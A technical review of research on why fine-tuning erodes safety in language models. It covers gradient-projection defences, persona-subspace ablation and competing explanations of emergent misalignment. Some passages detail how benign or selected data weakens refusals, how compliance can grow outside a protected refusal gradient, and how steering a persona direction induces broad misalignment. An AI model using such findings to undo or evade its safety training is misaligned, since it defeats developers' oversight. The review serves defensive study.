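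The researchers call the loss of safety under these conditions inevitable, but their proof does not quite establish that. Their lower bound on the damage subtracts an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The safe settings may also lie along a curve. Suppose safety depends on y − ½bx² instead of y. The damage is λ(a − b)²t⁴/8, so if a = b, training follows the curve and does no damage to this order, even though all three conditions hold at the start. An appendix covers the case where the sensitive directions rotate, but only if the coupling γ is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

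### What the experiments measured

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, then gave the fine-tuned models 520 harmful requests. Another model rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The "selected instructions" are ordinary requests whose gradients resemble those of harmful data.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
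|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Maths | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

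They also computed an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, which measures how far each model's weights had moved along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for models trained on bad advice and harmful answers than for those trained on harmless data. But it did not clearly distinguish the selected instructions, and with LoRA it did not track harmfulness.

These results show that damaged models had often moved along sensitive directions. But the score uses only the total change in the weights, so it cannot show whether the models started out perpendicular to those directions and then curved towards them. The researchers did not measure γ or test whether damage grows as t⁴. They consider the necessary second derivatives to require too much computation, although one could approximate (∇g)g by comparing the gradients before and after a small step.

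The researchers also offer this geometry as a complement to OpenAI's persona explanation of emergent misalignment. Two of their datasets come from research on emergent misalignment, but they tested the models only on harmful requests, so the experiments are about weakened refusals.

### Re-estimating the subspace

The theorem describes ordinary training without a projection. In the two-weight model, removing the y component from every gradient would keep y at 0, even if the developer never updated the estimate. A fixed projection applied at every step fails only if it protects the wrong directions or the right ones change.

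The curved version shows what happens when the sensitive direction changes. Suppose safety depends on y − ½x², with λ = 1, and fine-tuning pushes only x. If a developer always protects y, it stays at 0, so when x reaches 1 the model is ½ away from the safe curve and the loss is 0.125. If the developer instead re-estimates the sensitive direction before each of 100 steps that raise x by 0.01, y can follow the curve. The model then ends up only 0.005 away, with a loss of 0.0000125. The remaining error comes from following a curve in short straight steps, and smaller steps would reduce it.

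SPF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, re-estimates its subspace from one refusal at every step. For plain gradient descent, and assuming that the projection removes the whole safety gradient, they prove that the expected total rise in the safety loss is at most

Lₛη · (fall in task loss) + ½LₛLη³Tσ²

where η is the step size, T is the number of steps, Lₛ and L limit how quickly the safety and task gradients can change, and σ² is the noise in the task gradient. If a developer halves η and doubles T, and the task loss falls by the same amount, the first term halves and the second shrinks to a quarter. Re-estimation therefore answers much of the curvature objection, but at the cost of smaller steps as well as the 28% of extra training time that SPF needed.

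Other methods save computation or correct the drift afterwards. *GradShield* (2026) uses safety gradients to identify harmful training examples. It computes these gradients only once, on the initial model and a single safety example, because repeating the calculation throughout training takes a lot of computation. As a result, it doesn't account for safety directions that change during training. *SPARD* (2026) waits until the safety loss exceeds a chosen limit, then takes a step that would return the loss to that limit if the loss were linear. In the first two-weight example at t = 1, with a limit of 0, one correction would halve the drift from 0.5 to 0.25 and reduce the loss from 0.125 to 0.031. This works whatever caused the drift, as long as the drift shows up in the loss on the safety examples.

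Some measurements suggest that the geometry does change during fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 59.6%. In the matrix that produces the last layer's output, the largest eigenvalue of F for refusals grew by a factor of 11.2. In a separate model trained to answer science questions, the same fine-tuning increased the corresponding eigenvalue for those questions by a factor of only 1.2.

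Refusal training had first reduced the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, which fits poorly with the idea that safety lies in sharply curved regions. This drop and the later increase may both partly reflect how the researchers estimated F. They used gradients from refusals that the model had trained on, and those gradients shrink as the model learns to predict the refusals. The gradients grow again once fine-tuning makes refusals less likely, so the later increase could be a consequence of lost safety as well as a cause. This doesn't explain why the middle layers continued to flatten.

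Guo and colleagues also selected the 100 instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety. After training on these, the original Llama model still gave 52.7% harmful answers, compared with 76.2% after training on random instructions. In a test that used another selection method and the model trained on 10,000 refusals, the low-conflict instructions did more damage than random ones, with 70.6% harmful answers compared with 63.4%. The researchers conclude that gradient conflict worsens the damage but is not necessary for it.

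However, they selected the instructions before fine-tuning, so conflicts could have developed later. SPF checks for conflicts at every step. The training was also harsh enough that training the original model on random instructions lowered its general knowledge score from 68.6% to 55.0%. The guarantee holds only for small steps, so it offers little assurance when the weights change that much.

Nobody seems to have compared SPF with an otherwise identical version that keeps its first subspace, a comparison that would show how much re-estimation contributes. The nearest evidence comes from OGPSA, which protected factual accuracy when its directions were updated regularly but not when they were computed only once.

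### Overlap with general learning

Re-estimation cannot help if the directions that matter for safety also matter for everything else. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took candidate directions from the difference between an aligned model and its base model, as Safe LoRA does, and from the change that refusal and harmlessness training made to the base model. They then ran three tests on weights and one on activations.

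The researchers first fine-tuned models separately on maths and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the candidate directions. Both kinds of update had about the same share of their squared size along these directions. Keeping the candidate directions generally preserved more of both the maths skill and the harmfulness than keeping random directions did. The researchers conclude that any update along the candidate directions has a large effect.

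They then mixed 20% harmful answers into the maths data and removed the candidate safety directions from the finished update. This worked worse than removing random directions, because maths accuracy fell faster while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

One test on the mixed data fits this pattern less well. It kept only a quarter of the directions in Qwen2.5-7B. Maths accuracy was 75% with either the strongest candidates or random directions, but the harmfulness score was 1.56 with the candidates and about 1.40 with random directions, compared with 1.30 for the original model. The higher score with the candidates is a small sign of specificity, though the model had little maths left to learn.

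The third test compared the main directions of different updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂, their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. A dedicated safety subspace should make the harmful update overlap most with the alignment update, since both change safety. Instead, it overlapped most with the maths update. In the models that had received safety training, the largest overlap was between the maths and safety updates. Part of this pattern may come from the training procedure, because the maths and harmful updates both started from the same aligned model, whereas the alignment update started from the base model.

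Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations from 5,000 maths prompts with those from two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths. But this test compares only the directions in which activations are largest, and a smaller direction could still separate the prompts. Suppose that two sets of activations both vary along x and y with a variance of 1, but z is always 0.1 in one set and −0.1 in the other. The main directions overlap completely because only 0.5% of the squared size lies along z, yet z separates the two sets perfectly. Persona vectors are differences between average activations, so the test can miss them in the same way.

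### Few directions, but shared ones

The low-rank results behind SPF mostly measure something different from these findings, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Low rank means that a few directions contain most of the safety gradient, but other gradients can still overlap with those directions. For example, if the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the maths gradient is (0.8, 0.6), safety has the lowest possible rank, and protecting it still removes 64% of the maths gradient's squared length.

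Low rank isn't unique to safety either. Guo and colleagues put the rank of F at 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions. Zhang and colleagues measured gradients in Llama and found that 100 directions contained 96% of the squared size for safety, 77% for maths and 70% for code. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that 20 directions from a safety gradient were enough to restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning. A small correction was therefore sufficient, but those 20 directions may also have other effects.

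Ponkshe and colleagues used total differences between models, which contain much besides safety, and projected each update once, after training. SPF instead projects during training, using the current safety gradient. It protects only about 0.25% of the directions, while the smallest subspace Ponkshe and colleagues tested contained 1%.

The two do conflict over how far the result generalises. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that projection is unlikely to reduce harmfulness without a comparable loss of useful learning, but SPF reduced harmfulness on a mixture of maths and harmful answers with almost no loss in maths. The objection applies much better to Safe LoRA, which reduced narrow and broad misalignment by similar amounts in Kaczér and colleagues' tests. Overlap probably limits SPF too, since its maths score fell when it protected 100 directions.

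### How to interpret a failed projection

A projection can fail because it protects the wrong directions, as the difference between two models may do. It can also protect too few. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, consider a layer that applies weights W to an input h, followed by a function f. To first order, fine-tuning changes its output by

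f′(Wh) ⊙ (WΔh + ΔWh)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A projection can make ΔWh zero for harmful prompts, but if earlier layers change what they pass on, WΔh remains. The objection does not apply when every layer is fully protected, as in the ideal case of GuardSpace. In practice, developers often protect only some matrices and directions. Peng and colleagues themselves project one matrix per layer, and add a penalty that keeps safety-related activations close to their original values.

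A gradient computed from a single refusal can also miss changes that make the model comply. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 60% of the time, "I" (as in "I can't") 39.9% of the time and "Sure" 0.1% of the time. The gradient for making "Sorry" more likely has components of 0.4, −0.399 and −0.001 on the scores of the three words, so it mostly reflects the choice between two ways of refusing. An update that raises only the score of "Sure" is almost perpendicular to this gradient, but raising that score by 7 increases the probability of "Sure" to 52%. Re-estimating the gradient during training would help, because its component on "Sure" reaches −0.52 as "Sure" becomes more likely.

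Something similar may happen in real models. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliance rose higher. Making the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights.

Taking a very small projected step can help distinguish these failures. If the safety loss still rises in proportion to the step size, the subspace is wrong or incomplete. If the loss rises only after many steps, either the sensitive directions have moved or second-order errors have accumulated. Re-estimating the subspace at the end and comparing it with the original would show whether the directions moved. A random subspace of the same dimension would again be a useful control.

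The same caution applies to emergent misalignment. A projection built from refusals could fail because bad advice uses other directions. Those directions might represent a persona or just a set of features that don't amount to one, so the failure alone doesn't favour the persona account. When the projected directions come from a persona, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, failure doesn't refute that account either, because training could strengthen the same persona through weights or directions that the projection didn't constrain. Evidence for the persona account would have to show that training strengthened a persona representation in this way, and that blocking the route stopped the misalignment from spreading.

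## Removing the same directions from activations and from weight gradients

The persona projection that failed to reduce misalignment comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, in which the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Removing the persona subspace from the model's activations throughout training prevented broad misalignment, but removing the same subspace from the weight gradients changed almost nothing. Several details of the experiments weaken the apparent conclusion that misalignment spreads through a persona that gradient constraints cannot affect.

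### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues had already removed directions from activations during training in 2025, using Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT). The developer first fine-tunes a model until it becomes misaligned, then compares it with the original to find candidate directions. These come either from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder. A person interprets the candidates and selects those that seem related to the misalignment. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again while projecting those directions out of its activations, and stops projecting after training.

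*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT, using directions from principal component analysis, reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. According to Nadaf, the CAFT paper also found that removing the leading principal components without interpreting them stopped the misalignment, but the model no longer learned the intended task. Nadaf adds that in the same paper, mixing 100 harmless examples into the training data worked as well as CAFT. Kaczér and colleagues found much the same with general chat data. CAFT is therefore mainly useful when a developer cannot change the training data.

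The projection in CAFT is just arithmetic, but it preserved performance on the intended task only when a person had first judged what the directions meant. A mechanical account, which could not rely on that judgment, would need another way to choose the directions.

### Extracting a persona from identical text

CAFT needs a misaligned model to find its directions. Nadaf extracted a subspace from the original model instead, so training on bad advice cannot have created it. The extraction has three steps:

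1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. The model reads its answer again behind a prompt that describes the writer as giving dangerously reckless guidance, and once more behind a prompt that describes the writer as carefully cautious.
3. At each layer, one averages the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracts.

δ = mean(h, reckless prompt) − mean(h, cautious prompt)

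Runjin Chen and colleagues compute the persona vectors they introduced for preventative steering by comparing different answers, so the vectors mix the writer's character with the writer's word choice. Here the answer is the same token for token, so δ can only reflect the prompt before it.

Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four strongest directions for each domain. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 is complete overlap. That is 657 times the overlap expected from random subspaces, but high overlap is not specific to personas, since the same procedure gave 0.455 for prompts that differed in topic and 0.801 for prompts that differed in style. Only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, which is more informative because it means that most of the persona subspace is not a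 writing style.

The subspace could still represent something simpler than a character. A prompt about a reckless writer also leads the model to predict harmful advice, and the subspace may represent that prediction.

### Inference and accumulation

Nadaf gives two explanations of why narrow training has broad effects. In the inference account, which is essentially the persona account, the model treats bad advice as evidence about the advice's author and revises a representation of that author that it uses on every topic.

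On the accumulation account, training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of these also happen to control other behaviour. This is only one kind of mechanical account. Another, the "explaining away" of Bhalla and colleagues, is compatible with a representation that existed before training and serves many topics. Evidence against accumulation is therefore not evidence against mechanical accounts in general.

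### One subspace, two places

For the interventions, Nadaf used a version of the subspace with up to four directions at each of three middle layers. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors along these directions at one layer. During training, the activation projection replaces the residual stream h at every token with

h − QQᵀh

It also removes those directions from the gradient that flows back to earlier layers. All tests of the trained model ran with the projection off.

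The weight projection acts on the matrix B of a LoRA adapter, whose columns determine which directions the adapter can write into the residual stream. With U combining the directions from all three layers, each training step replaces the gradient ∇B with

∇B − UUᵀ∇B

Another language model judged the answers to general questions. The table gives the percentage of those answers that were both coherent and misaligned. It also gives the percentage of answers in the training domain that showed the narrow behaviour, reckless financial advice.

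| Intervention | Misaligned | Misaligned, controls | Narrow behaviour | Narrow, no projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during training | 0.0 | 27.7 (no projection), 27.5 (random subspace) | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| Removed from the weight gradient | 26.6 | 26.7 (no projection) | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| Only these directions kept in the weight gradient | 11.5 | 26.7 (no projection) | 50.7 | 80.1 |
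| Removed from activations after training | 17.7 | 27.9 (no projection), 28.2 (random subspace) | – | – |
| Added to the untouched model | 45.4 | 0.0 (random vector) | – | – |

The protection from the activation projection was robust. Misalignment stayed at 0.02% after a second pass through the data, and at 0.0% when Nadaf trained the model on reckless advice about extreme sports. The subspace overlaps with a direction associated with being an assistant, but removing the shared part first made no difference.

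The last row comes from adding the strongest persona direction to a model that had received no bad advice. Misalignment rose with the amount added, and at 45.4% it exceeded the fine-tuned model's, while 98% of answers remained coherent. (Counting every answer equally and including those on subjects close to the training domains gives 58.3%.) This agrees with Vetter and colleagues' steering experiments in other models. The result shows that the direction can produce broad misalignment, but not that fine-tuning normally causes misalignment through it.

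Removing any heavily used subspace might disrupt training on bad advice, and the random control does not test for this. Four random directions out of 5,120 contain on average 0.08% of the squared size of the activations, whereas the model makes measurable use of the persona directions. The style and topic subspaces, which the extraction had already produced, would make better controls.

### How training gets round the weight projection

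A small calculation shows why the two projections can differ so much. Suppose a trained layer adds b₁ along the persona direction and b₂ along some other direction. A later, frozen layer converts half of the second amount into the persona direction, whose final strength is

p = b₁ + 0.5b₂

Suppose training pushes p towards 1, with a loss of ½(1 − p)² and both weights starting at 0. Ordinary gradient descent ends at b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = 0.4. If a weight projection holds b₁ at 0, b₂ grows to 2 and p still reaches 1. If an activation projection sets p to 0 after the later layer, no gradient passes through the projection, so both weights stay at 0.

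The persona direction in this calculation could stand for anything, such as writing in capitals. The two projections differ because layers feed into one another, as in Peng and colleagues' objection about protecting refusals. This difference therefore does not favour the persona account over a mechanical one.

The weight projection may also have had very little to remove. It applies directions found in activations, unchanged, to weight updates. In an earlier version of the experiment, their overlap with the weight directions through which fine-tuning changes behaviour was roughly what chance would produce, although Nadaf no longer has the data behind that measurement. In published models that had become misaligned, the persona directions contained about 0.3% of the weight update. If that refers to squared size, it is close to the 0.23% that 12 random directions out of 5,120 would contain,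 so blocking these directions would constrain training very little.

Training can use the persona directions when no others are available. When Nadaf kept only the component of the gradient along these directions, 11.5% of answers were misaligned. A run restricted to 12 random directions would show whether this result is specific to the persona directions.

The two arms also differed in which weights they trained, with adapters on seven kinds of weight matrix in the activation arm but only on the two kinds that write to the residual stream in the weight arm. Misalignment without a projection was similar in both arms (27.7% and 26.7%), so this difference probably does not explain a gap of nearly 27 points. A direct comparison would apply the activation projection while training only those two kinds of matrix, but the study did not include that run.

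### The missing financial advice

Nadaf had decided beforehand that a successful intervention should keep the narrow behaviour within 5 points of its usual rate, but the activation projection lowered that rate by 90 points, to zero. Prevention that also stops the model from learning the narrow behaviour is a much weaker result than inoculation prompting or CAFT achieved.

The problem looks somewhat worse than it is because the same alignment score, from 0 to 100, determines both outcomes. General answers count as misaligned below 30, and financial answers count as showing the narrow behaviour below 50. Anything that improves all answers lowers both rates, so the fall in the narrow behaviour is not an independent finding. Reckless financial advice may also be part of the trait that spreads, in which case no projection could remove the trait and keep the advice.

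The protected model's average alignment score was about 93, close to the untouched model's 95, so it may have learned almost nothing from the bad advice. Nadaf measured only this model's alignment, coherence and narrow behaviour, not its general abilities or whether it could still write as a bad character. It is therefore unclear from this study whether the method removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent such characters.

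Another possibility is that the model did learn the bad advice, but in a form that depends on the projection. The untouched model's activations lie on the cautious side of the persona direction. If an ordinary assistant is at −1 and a reckless adviser at 1, for example, the projection holds the model at 0 during training, halfway to the reckless adviser, and switching it off returns the model to −1. This resembles weak preventative steering. The explanation would also fit Drake and Eberstadt's finding that steering activations away from a persona direction during training can increase misalignment. Testing the trained model with the projection still on would show whether the bad advice comes back.

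Other experiments suggest that the loss of the narrow task is avoidable. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt projected a single persona direction out of activations while training on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept the narrow coding skill. With a random direction, misalignment was 4.4%. In *BLOCK-EM*, the setting that reduced misalignment by 95% also raised performance in the training domain by about 25%. These results are better evidence than Nadaf's zero that internal features related to misalignment help it spread, because the models demonstrably learned something from training.

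### Weight directions from misaligned models

A weight projection can also use directions taken from weights. Nadaf decomposed the weight updates of three published models that had become misaligned through training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and kept eight output directions that the updates shared. In a new fine-tune on risky financial advice, 17.1% of the squared size of the B matrices lay along these eight directions, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. One of the three source models had been trained on the same kind of data, which may account for part of the overlap.

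Blocking these directions had a modest effect. The main measure was the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, averaged over a set of questions. Blocking the directions lowered this difference by 0.54, from −34.6, while blocking eight random directions lowered it by 0.15. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.052 when each question counts once) and comes from one training run per condition.

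The constraint also made the model less ready to write a villain's dialogue, explain malware or criticise insecure code when asked. A second margin, which measured this readiness, fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while blocking random directions left it at 9.56. The method for finding the eight directions didn't involve describing a character, yet blocking them made the model worse at portraying bad ones. A persona representation would explain this, but so would a general fall in the probability of harmful-sounding text, which lowers both margins by construction. Nadaf tried only full removal, and a weaker constraint might have kept the benefit without this side effect.

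The experiment matters most for interpreting the earlier null result. It uses the same arithmetic as the ineffective weight projection and changes only the directions. The null result is therefore much stronger evidence against copying directions from activations than against constraining weights in general.

### Editing the weights after training

Nadaf also tried to remove the persona from trained weights. Each of the three edits replaces a weight matrix or weight update W with W − UUᵀW for some set of directions U. The edits again use directions from activations without converting them.

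One edit was meant to remove a part of the misaligned disposition that was separate from the ability to portray bad characters. It lowered the misalignment margin by 0.23 and the margin for portraying characters by 0.46, so it did not selectively reduce misalignment. The difference between the two reductions was within the margin of error.

Another edit subtracted the persona component from the weight updates of the three published misaligned models. It did not reduce misalignment more than it reduced the narrow behaviour in any of them. The component made up only 0.3% of each update, so a large effect would have been surprising.

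The remaining edit removed the persona subspace from six weight matrices of the untouched model. Nadaf then added the persona direction to the activations and found that the edited model was no harder to make misaligned. The margin crossed the chosen threshold at the same dose as before the edit and rose 21% more steeply. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

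However, this test was hard to pass because the edit stops six matrices from writing along the persona direction, and the injection then adds that direction to their output. Later layers respond to it as before because the edit doesn't change them. The other matrices that write to the residual stream can also still represent the persona, which would explain why the second extraction found it.

Of the three edits, only the subtraction from the published models changed weights that were already misaligned. The other two changed the original model, and none of the three tests included generated answers. The results are a good reason to doubt edits based on unconverted activation directions. They do not rule out weight editing in general, because nobody has tried removing the eight shared weight directions after training.

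Removing the persona direction from activations after training worked better, lowering misalignment by 36%. Drake and Eberstadt found that it reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing the persona direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

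### Other tests of inference against accumulation

If a model infers something about the author, the same insecure code should have a different effect when the user has a legitimate reason to ask for it. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the misalignment margin. Insecure code raised it about 7% more than the educational version did, but harmless chat raised it more than either, as did insecure code with the answers shuffled among the requests. After training, misalignment rates were higher for the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%) than for insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). The effect of intent is detectable but small, and it did not predict how the models behaved.

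The same calculation gave a clearer result for inoculation. A prompt that made the bad answers less surprising reduced how strongly the first gradient step would push the model towards misalignment, and a scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. This gradient-based result matches Tan and colleagues' finding that the effect depends on the prompt's meaning. Nadaf did not go on to train the models, so it is unknown whether the difference would last.

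Nadaf also tested spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. Under the inference account, bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence about the author than the same amount on one subject. Nadaf used the sum of four separately trained adapters as the accumulation account's prediction. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than the summed adapters did. But aligned answers had also become more likely, and when the measure included them, joint training scored 9.2 lower than the summed adapters. Judged misalignment was 26.9% for the mixture and 15.4% on average for single domains, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

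Even a clear advantage for joint training could arise without any inference about authors. When layers multiply one another's weights, the effects of training do not simply add up, as in the earlier model of absorption with products of weights. If two datasets strengthen the same pair of weights, training on both together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate updates, whatever those weights represent.

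### Which conclusions hold up

All of these experiments come from a single-author preprint and use one 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. Emergent misalignment also varies greatly between models, and Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. The best-supported findings, which other groups have reproduced by different means, are that persona-related directions can induce broad misalignment in an untouched model and that removing such directions from activations during training reduces misalignment far more than removing random ones.

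Nadaf's stronger claim is that misalignment needs the subspace to form. The activation result is compatible with this, but it is weak evidence because the model also did not learn the narrow task. Comparing it with the weight-gradient result adds little, because training hardly needed the directions that were removed from the gradients.

Misalignment that persists after persona directions are removed would be evidence against the persona account. The weight-gradient result is not such evidence, because the persona directions in the activations could still change. The 17.7% that remained after removal from a finished model comes closer, but the removal may just have been incomplete, as Drake and Eberstadt's lower rate with removal at every layer suggests. A projection that left the narrow task intact, with the style subspace as a control, would test both accounts more fairly.

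## Explaining broad misalignment by distance, capacity and loss

One can test the persona account by removing a persona subspace, or by checking whether other factors predict how misalignment spreads. If the spread depends on how similar a question is to the training data, how easily training can lower the loss, or how many directions an adapter can change, the concept of a persona may add little to the explanation. The evidence for these predictors is uneven, and the study that uses them most also relies on a persona direction.

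### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They then asked whether the original model's activations could have shown which questions would later draw misaligned answers. Their test set contained 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of user conversations. They had chosen these because a small model told to be evil could give an evil answer to each of them. For a prompt x, they computed

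distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where h(x) is the original model's activation at the last token of the prompt and μ is the average activation over the training prompts. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evil from 0 to 100.

The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73, compared with only −0.07 in the original models, so the trend came from the fine-tuning.

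The figure of −0.73 makes distance look like a better predictor than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and correlated the bin averages, using the layer that gave the best result for each model. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the evil score is a linear function of distance plus independent noise, the correlation r for single prompts and the correlation R for bins of 20 satisfy

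r²/(1 − r²) = (1/20) · R²/(1 − R²)

Their average linear correlation of −0.718 then corresponds to roughly −0.22 for single prompts, so distance would explain only about 5% of the variation between prompts.

Some of the trend may also reflect how much room a prompt leaves for misbehaviour. A request for advice leaves more room than a request for a translation. Open-ended prompts were closer to the three advice datasets but not to the insecure-code dataset, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

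Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, the evil scores for a question varied by 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. These changes correlated with distance at no more than 0.12 in absolute value. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's evil scores predicted them much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But fitting it required knowing how evil the answers were, so unlike distance, it relies on reference to a character.

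### Changing the format of the data

If distance matters, the format of the training data should matter too. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice and the dataset on unpopular tastes as programming tasks, and the insecure code as advice to programmers. In the programming version of the tastes data, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the line about out-of-tune recorder solos. Changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The researchers attribute this to the standard test questions, which read like requests for advice and so lie closer to training data written as advice.

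The result for insecure code is unclear. If distance is the cause, rewriting the code as advice should increase misalignment. Li and colleagues state that the advice format produces more misalignment than the code format, but they also describe misalignment dropping after conversion in either direction. The persona account could explain a drop when the medical data is converted to code as well, because a wrong rule for blood donation looks like a bug in a function but like carelessness about people in a reply to a worried donor.

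The format also affected the misalignment direction, which is the average activation on a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported cosine similarities above 0.8 between directions from different misaligned models. Removing one of these directions also realigned models trained on other datasets. Li and colleagues found comparably high similarities only between directions from datasets in a conversational format.

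| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and tastes as code | −0.12 |

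Removing the wrong direction could increase misalignment. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing a direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues did not report the effect of removing a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the rise is specific to insecure code.

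These results are evidence against a single evil direction that every harmful dataset strengthens. They are compatible with several partly related characters, and Wang and colleagues had already found ten directions that control misalignment in GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt, who do use the persona concept, also found only partial overlap. They rescaled the activation space so that directions with large natural variation would not dominate the comparison. After rescaling, the cosine similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs. The similarity between the financial and sports advice directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04, so even the apparent similarity of the advice datasets may come largely from the general shape of activation space.

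### What a distance trend can refute

In their most direct argument against personas, Li and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with models that are only playing an evil character. They gave four models either a system prompt to act evil or eight examples of evil answers. They then correlated the evil scores with distance from the insecure-code data, this time on 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
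|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

They conclude that prompted personas show no distance trend. The average trend under the evil system prompt is near zero, but only because strong trends in opposite directions in different models cancel out. Olmo's trend under the system prompt was as strong as its trend after fine-tuning. The prompted models do differ from one another far more than the fine-tuned ones, but this is a weaker contrast than the averages suggest.

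The persona account also gives a reason to expect prompted and fine-tuned models to differ. An evil system prompt is present in every conversation, so the character need not depend on the question. A fine-tuned model has no such instruction and can only respond to the question itself. If it has learned a "conditional persona", as Dubiński and colleagues suggest, the character should appear more often on questions that resemble the training data, which would produce the same distance trend.

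A single linear layer shows why the trend fits both accounts. Suppose that a training example with activation h₀ pushes the layer's output along a direction v. One gradient step then changes the weights by ηvh₀ᵀ, so the output for another prompt with activation h changes by

ηv(h₀ · h)

The dot product determines how much of the change reaches the new prompt, and v determines what the change does. If h₀ is (1, 0), a prompt at (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of the change and a prompt at (0.28, 0.96) receives 28%. These percentages are the same whether v makes the model write a certain kind of code or adopt a malicious character. Because a correlation with distance concerns only the dot product, it can rule out the idea that fine-tuning switches on a malicious character at full strength in every conversation, but it can't rule out that v is a character.

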